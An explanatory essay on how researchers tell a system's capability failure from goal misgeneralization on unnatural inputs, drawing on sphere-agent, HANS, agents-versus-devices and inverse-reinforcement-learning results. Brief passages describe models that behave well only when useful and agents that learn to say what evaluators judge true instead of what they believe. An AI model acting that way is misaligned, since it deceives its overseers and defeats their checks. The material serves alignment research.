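# How to tell competence breakdown from revealed preference on unnatural test inputs

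## The question, the terms and a first example

A machine-learning system acquires its behavior from examples or rewards, and several different goals can fit the same training record equally well. To find out which goal a trained system pursues, researchers change its inputs so that two candidate goals would lead to different behavior, and observe what it does. The changed inputs are often unlike anything in training, so odd behavior may show that the system favors something its designers did not intend, or only that its abilities have stopped working. This ambiguity arises with image classifiers, programs that judge sentences, game-playing agents and language models that carry out tasks.

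### One agent, two failures

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and colored spheres, and its task is to visit the spheres in an order that changes at random from episode to episode. It gets a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for reaching a wrong one. In training, the agent was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes vanished partway through. The agent got no reward for following the bot, but following it was an easy way to learn the order. After training, the agent usually got the order right on the first try and remembered it once the bot had gone.

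In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent from then on.

In another test, they left the view unchanged and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in a wrong order and never vanishes. The agent followed it, steering around obstacles as skillfully as before, and collected one penalty after another. Its score was far below the 0 or 1 that doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned. An agent that had learned the intended task would have followed the anti-expert only until the first penalty and then started exploring.

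The flipped run is a competence breakdown, a failure in which a system's abilities stop working on an input, so that its behavior is weak evidence of what it pursues. That run is not a reason to think the agent likes the top of the map. The anti-expert run looks like a revealed preference, meaning what a system's choices show it to favor when it could have chosen otherwise. The phrase comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to infer what people prefer from what they buy. The strong axiom of revealed preference, as Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) state it in *Supplement to Preferences*, concerns cases in which someone chooses X when Y is available. It forbids such choices from forming a circle, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

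The condition "when Y is available" matters just as much for a machine. The sphere agent could certainly reach other spheres. It also observed its past rewards, so Shah and colleagues call it straightforward "in principle" for the agent to realize its mistake. But its path does not show whether this particular network could have responded to a run of penalties by starting a new search. Partly for this reason, their definition of a goal failure also requires that the system be able to do the intended task in the test setting.

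### Names for goals and failures

The intended goal is what the designers trained the system to achieve, which here is to visit the spheres in the correct order. The behavioral objective is the goal that best describes what the system's behavior achieves, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. With the anti-expert, the agent's behavioral objective is to follow its partner. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term, points out that on a loose reading even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, to behave like a bottle cap. Such a description is useful only when it predicts something beyond the behavior it came from.

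A proxy is a feature or goal that correlates with the intended one in training but may not later. For the sphere agent, the proxy was following the partner. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then fit the training data equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent has to go to either a door or a red object.

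*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways a system can fail outside its training conditions. In capability misgeneralization the system acts incompetently, while in goal misgeneralization it competently advances a goal other than the intended one. The flipped view produced capability misgeneralization, and the anti-expert produced goal misgeneralization.

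Goal misgeneralization also differs from a fault in the instructions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "goal misspecification". In those cases, the goal that a developer or user sets poorly represents what they want. In one experiment the report gives as an example, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. The sphere agent, by contrast, received correct rewards throughout.

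### Unnatural inputs and the tests that use them

The training distribution is the range of inputs a system meets in training and how often each kind occurs. An input can fall outside it in more than one way. Very few of the possible ways to fill a grid of pixels look like a photograph, and researchers picture those few as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. An off-manifold input lies outside the region that natural or training data occupy, usually because someone has edited it. The flipped view is a good candidate, since every frame reached the agent upside down. The anti-expert is a milder change, because each frame shows a familiar world and a familiar partner, and only the partner's route is new. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin in a game, and the agent playing it still went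 to the coin's usual place. To show a capability failure in the same game, they changed the contrast of the agent's images.

A useful test needs situations in which the rival goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a shift toward such situations a "proxy-distinguishing" distribution shift. A fraction α of the training situations distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and a larger fraction β of the later situations do. The worrying case is when α is close to zero, so that training hardly ever penalizes the proxy, and β is close to one.

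One way researchers build these situations is with a minimal edit, a small change meant to alter one feature and leave the rest alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) removes the director's name from a favorable film review. The review is still favorable, so a program that now classifies it differently was relying on the name.

A contrast set is a cluster of such edits around one test item, most of which change the correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dataset builders write these edits by hand. In one example, a program must judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of pictures. The original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs face to face. Changing the dogs to cats, or two to three, makes it false. Across ten datasets, performance fell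 by as much as 25% on the contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues add that the method has only negative predictive power, meaning that it can expose a wrong rule but cannot confirm that a system has learned the right one.

Challenge sets are larger collections aimed at a chosen ability or a suspected shortcut. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists checking how models handle specific linguistic phenomena as one of their main purposes. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a challenge set called HANS for programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the programs answered "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the first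 sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words. In MNLI, the programs' training dataset, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. All four programs tested scored well on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%.

In a cue-conflict image, two cues such as shape and texture point to different answers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) put the texture of elephant skin on a picture of a cat. A standard image classifier had classified the original picture as a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence, but it classified the altered one as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and no cat was among its top three answers. People nearly always go by the shape. The result may not show a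 preference for texture, however. One objection, raised in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), is that the pasted texture also carries color and pieces of outline.

### Where the distinction came from

Writers on AI risk had separated failures of skill from failures of purpose before 2019, but two texts from that year set out the distinction in terms of capabilities and objectives. Hubinger and colleagues wrote about trained networks that themselves search for ways to reach some objective. They warned that such a system could competently do the wrong thing in new conditions, because "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not."

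Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote that paper, published a separate note on the contrast, *2-D Robustness* (2019), two months later. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single measure of how well a system keeps working in new conditions. Mikulik proposed two axes instead, roughly capability and alignment. A system can break, or it can robustly achieve an objective other than the one its designers trained it on. Mikulik matched these two failures to Paul Christiano's earlier split between benign and malign failures, and conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure. A drop in score does not show which axis the system has failed on.

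Experiments followed. Langosco and colleagues first wrote of "objective robustness failure" and then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

### Why the two failures need different remedies

Keeping them apart matters in practice because a fix for one can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues argue this with a hypothetical agent that plans ahead using two learned models. A transition model, written p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state from the last state and the action taken. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates how good each state is. The agent uses the two models to predict the outcomes of various action sequences and picks the sequence with the highest estimated total reward.

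Suppose this agent does badly somewhere new. If its predictions are at fault, a better transition model will probably help. If the reward model has a systematic bias, better predictions can make things worse, because the agent now plans more competently toward the wrong outcome. This is a thought experiment, but the sphere agent fits it. Practice with flipped images might well fix the first failure, but there is no reason to expect it to fix the second. Shah and colleagues suggest addressing the second by training with a wider range of partners, so that following is no longer always rewarded.

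The two kinds of failure also differ in how much harm they can do. Langosco and colleagues write that incompetence causes accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. Mikulik concluded that we might prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* added that capability failures may fade as systems grow while goal failures get worse, so a wrong diagnosis can also misdirect research.

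In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated runs rather than from a consistent wrong answer. How it changes with model size depends on the experiment, but they expect unpredictable accidents more than steady pursuit of a bad goal. They would shift research priorities accordingly.

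The same confusion can affect measurements of misbehavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a benchmark for models that become misaligned after further training on a narrow set of examples. For some behaviors, such as hallucination and sycophancy, it counts responses that depart from a reference answer as misaligned. A model that has forgotten the right fact, or become worse at resisting a misleading user, then scores as more misaligned even if its disposition has not changed. The benchmark therefore flags any model whose capability score falls more than five percentage points below the starting model's score. Models that lost more capability tended to show larger shifts in behavior, but lost capability alone did not explain the larger shifts in models trained on examples meant to induce misalignment.

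### The difficulty

All these tests depend on changing the input so that two goals lead to different behavior, and that is rarely the only thing that changes. Joshi and colleagues explain why this happens with text. To build an item in which the words overlap but the inference fails, a researcher has to keep the overlap fixed and alter something else that determines the answer, which the program must then also understand. HANS, for example, uses passive sentences and sentences that open with an adverb, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which are rare in MNLI. To avoid unfamiliar verbs, McCoy and colleagues used only those that appear at least 50 times in the relevant patterns in the MNLI training data, but this control does not cover every construction.

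Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on MNLI, on two groups of items in which the words overlap heavily but the inference fails. It was right on 56.2% of the items from HANS and 93.6% of those from MNLI itself. For a smaller model, BERT-base, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. The MNLI scores suggest that much of the models' errors on HANS came from unfamiliar grammar, although the HANS scores alone would make both models appear to follow word overlap.

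So an edit that separates two goals may also disable the abilities an agent needs to show either one. If Shah and colleagues had combined their two changes, the anti-expert and the flipped view, an agent whose goal was to follow its partner and an agent whose goal was to follow the correct order might both have got stuck near the top of the map.

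## Defining goal pursuit, and what any definition must assume

If an edit can either separate an agent's possible goals or disable the agent, researchers need a way to tell which it did. Langosco and colleagues compare how well a goal and a fixed habit each explain the agent's path. Shah and colleagues look at what the system could do after a little extra training. The two approaches can disagree, and both rest on assumptions that researchers cannot confirm by watching the agent.

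### Agents and devices

The comparison of goals with habits comes from philosophy. Daniel Dennett observed that people can predict a thing either from its physical makeup or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this choice into a calculation. The physical description works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. For a network that plays Go, the physical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

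A device, in this scheme, is a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a system whose outputs follow from a function it optimizes. Langosco and colleagues write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Every candidate reward function R has a prior weight η_agt(R), and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. Every candidate device d likewise has a weight η_dev(d) and a probability p_dev(τ | d). Summing over all the candidates gives an agent mixture and a device mixture:

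p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Under this definition, a policy (a system's rule for choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test runs. The probability of a goal R given a run τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), so the most likely goal is the one for which this product is largest.

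Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid where a system could move up, down, left or right. Each candidate goal was to reach one particular square, and all goals had equal weight. Each candidate agent made a best move toward its goal except for a fraction ε of the time, and the calculation averaged over all ε from 0 to 1. A device responded only to the kind of square ahead of it in the direction of its last move.

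No trained network took part. The researchers scripted four kinds of run:

- In the training conditions, the system takes the shortest path to a goal that is always on the same square.
- In the goal misgeneralization run, the goal has moved, but the system takes the shortest path to the old square.
- In the capability failure, the system knows one memorized path and starts somewhere else. It moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the memorized path, which it then follows.
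- In the robust run, the system takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so lower is better, and each extra unit means the run was about 2.7 times less probable.

| Run | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
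| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability of agency is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). For the capability failure, this is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.05. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6 between the scores, so rounding can account for the difference. In the goal misgeneralization run, the gap is 15.9 in favor of the agents, or odds of about eight million to one. The robust run looks just as agent-like, and only the reward distinguishes it from the goal misgeneralization run.

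The low figure for the capability failure does not mean that a habit explains it. Fifty random moves in four directions score 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, so the devices did no better than guessing, and the agents did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result from 100 random moves, with 141.64 for the devices and 144.11 for the agents, where guessing would score 138.6. They also tested a system that ran in circles for 25 steps. Guessing would score 34.7 there, but the devices scored 18.01 and the agents 37.48, so a simple reflex does explain that behavior. The devices can therefore win when the behavior is either noise or a reflex, and comparing their score with chance shows which it is.

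A system can act clumsily and still look more like an agent than a device. In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the system took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that was 36 steps away, and the agents still scored better than the devices, 72.04 to 83.53 (lower is better). But the result depends on which agents the mixture contains. When another system headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to a different one, agents with a single lasting goal scored 92.14, much worse than the devices' 64.49, while agents that could switch goals scored 30.30. Langosco and colleagues left goal-switching out of their calculation, so a competent agent that changed goals midway could be mistaken for a broken one.

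Orseau and colleagues' calculation can separate agents from devices clearly in the grid partly because its devices are so simple. They respond only to their last move and what is in front of them, although this still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. If the devices included every possible computer program, some of them would work out the best route to a goal and follow it. An agent's description as a device would then be longer than its description as an agent by at most a fixed amount, the length of the route-finding program.

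Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is usually hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For their video-game agents, they proposed a likely goal after watching the agents' behavior instead of computing the mixtures.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines the failure relative to one named proxy, which avoids an open-ended list of goals. A game level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. A policy misgeneralizes if, after the shift, it is optimal for the proxy but falls well short on the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck usually fails at both goals, so it does not count as misgeneralizing.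 The drawback is that someone has to identify the right proxy.

### Capability as what tuning can bring out

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that applies to any learning system, including classifiers and language models trained without rewards. They call a model capable of a task X in a setting Y if tuning it to do X well in Y is quick compared with learning X from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording a prompt or training on a small amount of data. The model's behavior is consistent with the goal of doing X in Y if it does X well there without any tuning.

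Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

They illustrate it with a program that books flights for a user called Alice. The program scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for flying at night. In one training example she chooses a nonstop night flight that costs 7 units over a night flight with one stop that costs 4 and a daytime flight with one stop that costs 8. With her weights the three flights score −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, which put the same flight first. But a program that learned these weights would give higher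 scores to expensive night flights, and in the test example it books the worst flight on Alice's list.

Since the program consists of three meaningful numbers, Shah and colleagues count changing them directly as quick tuning. The program is therefore capable of serving Alice's preferences, and its bad booking is goal misgeneralization. It is also capable of always picking the most expensive flight, but not of picking the trip with the fewest daytime flights, which would require a feature it lacks. Nobody can adjust a large neural network this neatly, and the definition sets no limit on how much tuning still counts as quick.

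Not every definition of goal misgeneralization includes a condition about capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons" from its training data. On that wording alone, even the sphere agent that got stuck when its view was upside down might count as goal misgeneralization.

### The mirrored maze

The two definitions disagree about a made-up agent that has learned to find cheese in many different mazes. The agent looks once at an overhead picture, plans a route and follows it. The test maze's walls are symmetrical from left to right. The agent starts at the bottom of the center line, and the cheese is in the top right corner. The researchers mirror the picture but leave the maze and the controls alone, so the cheese appears at the top left in the picture. The agent takes the shortest route to the top left corner, makes every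 turn cleanly and arrives at an empty square.

The agent earns little reward, and the goal "reach the top left square" predicts its every move. If the route has enough turns that no simple reflex would reproduce it, the agent mixture fits the moves better than simple reflexes do, and the behavior counts as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. But every candidate agent in their grid acts on its true position, so their mixture contains no agent that seeks the cheese but misreads the map.

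Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how much tuning the network would need to handle mirrored pictures. If it would need as much training as it took to learn mazes, it is not capable of the intended task here, and this is a capability failure. They argue that this extra condition more precisely picks out the cases that matter.

Suppose instead that twenty mirrored mazes are enough to correct the agent. The network is then capable of the task, and its behavior is consistent with another goal, so both definitions classify this as goal misgeneralization. Yet the agent may have had the same goal in both cases, differing only in how quickly it can relearn left and right. Quick tuning shows that the agent can learn the ability easily, but not that it had the ability when it chose its route.

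The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Orseau and colleagues tested a system that turned whenever it met a wall. The device mixture scored better, 20.09 to 45.55, though they note that an observer may be tempted to think the system "wants to avoid walls". Suppose training to find cheese had produced such a system, and a few examples were enough to make it search for cheese again. Shah and colleagues' three conditions would then hold, with following walls as the other goal, but the device mixture would still score better. Shah and colleagues ask that the other goal in their examples be a non-trivial task, and whether following walls is trivial enough to exclude is a matter of judgment.

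More runs of the mirrored maze, with the cheese in different places, could show that the agent is not simply heading for the top left corner. That would be the case if it went to the mirror image of the cheese's position each time. But the agent may be seeking the cheese and assuming the picture is accurate, or it may be seeking whatever place the picture shows. More runs could not separate these two explanations, because both predict the same path in every maze, mirrored or not.

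Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer what people want and believe from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behavior as the product of a reward function, beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor for the future. Behavior alone does not determine all three unless researchers add further restrictions. They can infer beliefs more easily if they already know the reward, as with a player serving in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Similarly, researchers who knew that the maze agent sought the cheese could conclude that it had misread the picture.

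### Any behavior fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. The usual methods assume that the person or system acts optimally, apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer how they plan as well as what they want.

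The proof assumes that the observer knows the environment completely and knows what the agent would do in every state. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the pair compatible. This is true because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

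Even a junction with two possible moves shows the problem. The cheese is always to the right, but the agent goes right when the picture is normal and left when it is mirrored. At least four pairs of planner and reward produce exactly this behavior.

| Interpretation | Reward for left and right, normal picture | Reward for left and right, mirrored picture | How the planner picks a move |
|---|---|---|---|
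| Seeks the cheese but misreads mirrored pictures | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Best move, with left and right swapped in mirrored pictures |
| Has no preference | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Right if normal, left if mirrored, whatever the reward |
| Wants exactly what it does | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Highest reward |
| Wants the opposite of what it does | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Lowest reward |

The left turn is a competence breakdown if the agent is seeking the cheese, but a revealed preference if the agent wants exactly what it does. The bottom three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct for any policy without learning anything about the agent.

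Choosing the simplest planner-reward pair doesn't reliably exclude the degenerate pairs, because they are always close to the simplest that exist. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives π, so any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce π and can't be much simpler than π itself. A degenerate pair is only slightly more complex than π, since it consists of π plus a few short instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever π does".

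The true pair is probably more complex. In one experiment on human bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details for every bias and specify which choices count as biased, which people dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this greater complexity but leave it as a conjecture. They did prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the behavior, so does the pair that reverses both the reward and the planner's response to it, and its program is at most slightly longer.

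These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but they would have to know that pair first.

The consequences can be serious for an assistant that tries to serve the goal it has inferred. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return a policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function consistent with the observations gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

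Two milder kinds of ambiguity were already familiar. The first is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, changes no choices. In the second, two different goals recommend the same behavior in one environment, but an observer can often separate them by watching an optimal agent in other environments, which is the purpose of minimal edits and challenge sets. By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can persist however many environments the observer sees, because a suitable planner can account for any new behavior.

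Later work finds problems even when researchers assume a particular kind of planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preference in economics and points out that human data differ visibly from what the standard assumptions predict. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, so their preference between two rewards can change as the earlier one approaches. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for such agents, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward to identify the right optimal policy.

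### Where the missing assumptions come from

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behavior and which goals are plausible. One is that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. They hope that a small set of such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

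Langosco and colleagues' definition makes such assumptions. It assumes that agents choose the best move except for random errors, which rules out the planner that swaps left and right. It also assumes that goals are single squares, which rules out "do whatever π does". These assumptions make the calculation possible and explain the verdict on the mirrored maze.

A stricter option is to assume the system makes no errors. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every change in its environment. Their example is a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and always reads zero. If the program's objective is to be right about the weather, and it learns of the fault, a robustly capable version will stop using the gauge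 and estimate the wind from other readings.

Under this assumption, competence breakdowns cannot occur, and every failure comes from the goal. Training still does not determine which goal the agent has. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behavior is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge to be true, which can differ from what it believes.

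Researchers usually have more information than the policy alone. Sometimes they know the goal because they wrote it. For example, some robots search for the movement that scores highest on a reward function engineers wrote by hand. If such a robot does badly in a new place because its search gets stuck, researchers don't have to infer what it was pursuing.

Researchers can also try to give a trained model a new goal. Suppose they prompt the maze agent, or train it briefly, to go to a marked square, and it finds the square in a mirrored picture. An agent that followed the same policy regardless of its goal would not have responded. The result is also evidence against the theory that the agent misreads mirrored pictures, but only if we assume that the prompt or training changed what the agent pursues and did not teach it to read those pictures. This assumption is safer when less training is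 needed, and a prompt is safer than further training because it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

Another possibility is to measure ability separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a method from Everitt and colleagues that does this for language models. The method estimates a model's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best performance those abilities allow on a larger task, and checks how close the model comes to it. A model that falls short counts as less willing to pursue the task, but it is not penalized for weak abilities. For unnatural inputs, the abilities would have to be estimated on inputs with the same edit, or the estimates would miss any loss of competence the edit causes.

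Evidence from inside a network could also help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well whenever that is useful to it. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can identify a network's goals by examining its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a second program to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for this to work. The experiment is limited, however, because it used raw weights from very simple networks, whereas other researchers look for goals in a network's activations, the values it computes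 while processing an input.

### Whether to talk about goals at all

Some researchers respond to these difficulties by giving goals a smaller role. In the objective-focused view, which Hubinger and colleagues set out in 2019, making a system safe involves specifying a good objective and making sure that the trained system pursues it. On this view, a system's capabilities are robust if it still performs well on its own behavioral objective in new conditions.

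The behavioral objective is hard to identify. If it is whatever reward function best fits everything the system does, it may turn out to be "do exactly this", as in the third row of the junction table. Every system then performs perfectly on its own objective, and capability failures disappear by definition. The sphere agent that got stuck would have the goal of being stuck. If the inference instead allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which behavior is a mistake and which is an unusual preference. If it uses only a limited set of observations, many goals will fit them but imply different behavior in new situations.

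In the generalization-focused view, which Rohin Shah has favored, designers first have to get the behavior they want in training and then make sure the system behaves acceptably everywhere else. Goals are useful on this view when they help predict what a system will do in new conditions. A system that runs on a mixture of rules of thumb may have no simple goal to find, but its behavior outside training matters just as much. Failures fall on a continuous spectrum from systems that do nothing sensible to systems that skillfully do something unwanted.

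Even on this view, where a failure falls on the spectrum matters, because a system that keeps its skills can do more damage. The mirrored-maze agent belongs near the skillful end under either explanation, since it moves efficiently to a place its designers did not intend. That may be enough to judge how much harm it could do in mirrored mazes. But researchers still have to decide between a misreading and a different goal to predict what the agent will do once someone corrects the picture, or whether more training on mirrored mazes will fix the failure.

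Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think any measurement shows only how well a chosen model of agents fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. Likewise, if an edit puts a goal out of reach, a test may not show whether the system is pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how an observer could tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this particular piece, or wants it only now.

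Some researchers propose watching how behavior develops in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the goal is. They could measure, for instance, how persistent a system is or how it responds to norms. They acknowledge that such simulations would have to anticipate how people will use AI agents.

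## What training leaves undetermined on unnatural inputs

A goal, or even a habit, may not explain what a system does far from the training data, because training may not have instilled one that applies there. Training adjusts a network until its outputs are good on the examples, but many different networks would do equally well on those examples. How they behave on other inputs depends on the architecture (the layout of the network), when training stops, and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the examples.

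### Where the data run out

In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained three small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The networks differed in their activation function, the curve each unit applies to its input. All three fitted the training range almost exactly. Beyond that range, a network with ReLU units continues in a straight line. Its slope at x = 3 is about 6, so its output follows 6x − 9 and reaches 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36. The network with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, flattened near 20 on one side of the range and 23 on the other. The network with GELU units, which are common in language models, followed the true curve more closely for a while, but at x = 200 a GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

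The examples did not determine what these networks should output outside the range, so we wouldn't say that the networks prefer different numbers. Large networks are underdetermined in the same way, but in many more dimensions. Rocha and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than data has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training set exactly and disagree elsewhere.

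However, training can determine a network's output even on a very unnatural input, far from the training data. For example, a ReLU network trained on |x| around zero extrapolates almost perfectly, because the true function consists of two straight lines.

### A classifier and a token it never saw

To find out which words a text classifier relies on, researchers often remove a word and measure how the output changes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a very small example to show what can go wrong. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To measure how much a word matters, they replace it with a placeholder called the MASK token and compare the outputs:

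importance of a word = f(word) − f(MASK)

Every input is one word long, so after the replacement all the inputs are identical, and f(MASK) is the same number for the whole dictionary. The dictionary contains no MASK token and therefore no evidence about what this number should be. (BERT did meet the token in its earlier general training, where it learned to fill in hidden words, but that training did not pair the token with a sentiment.)

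In an invented example, two copies of the classifier, trained from different seeds, both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The first copy gives MASK 0.90, but the second gives it 0.30. The importance of "wonderful" is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.65 in the second, although both give the word the same probability. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect them to show what the model learned from its data, but they partly depend on the seed and the designer's settings.

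Hase and colleagues also concede that, for one fixed model, replacing the word unambiguously caused the output to change. The model might have answered differently if its training had included MASK tokens, but then it would have been a different model. The measurement is therefore adequate for predicting what this classifier will do with the next MASK token, but it is unreliable evidence of how the classifier treats ordinary words. Similarly, flipping the sphere agent's view caused it to get stuck near the top of the map, but this doesn't mean that its training gave it any tendency to seek that spot.

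### Ten seeds and five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues then measured how much the manner of removal matters. They trained two language models, BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, from ten seeds each on two datasets. One was SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the other was SST-2, which asks whether a phrase from a film review is positive. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in five ways:

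- They blocked the model's attention to the token, so that the rest of the network ignored it.
- They put the MASK token in its place.
- They cut it out and closed the gap, which made the text shorter.
- They replaced its numerical representation with zeros.
- They had another model propose replacement words and combined the classifier's predictions over the proposals.

The removed tokens were the same each time, so differences in accuracy came from the method of removal. Blocking attention and inserting MASK lowered accuracy least. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and up to 5.48 for RoBERTa. With BERT on SST-2, zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than MASK tokens did. The proposed replacement words, which might seem the most natural edit, were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, possibly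 because a fluent replacement can add misleading evidence that a blank would not.

Next, they added edited inputs to the training data. Each batch now included a second copy of every text with most of its tokens removed and its label unchanged. Accuracy on edited inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Ordinary test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets.

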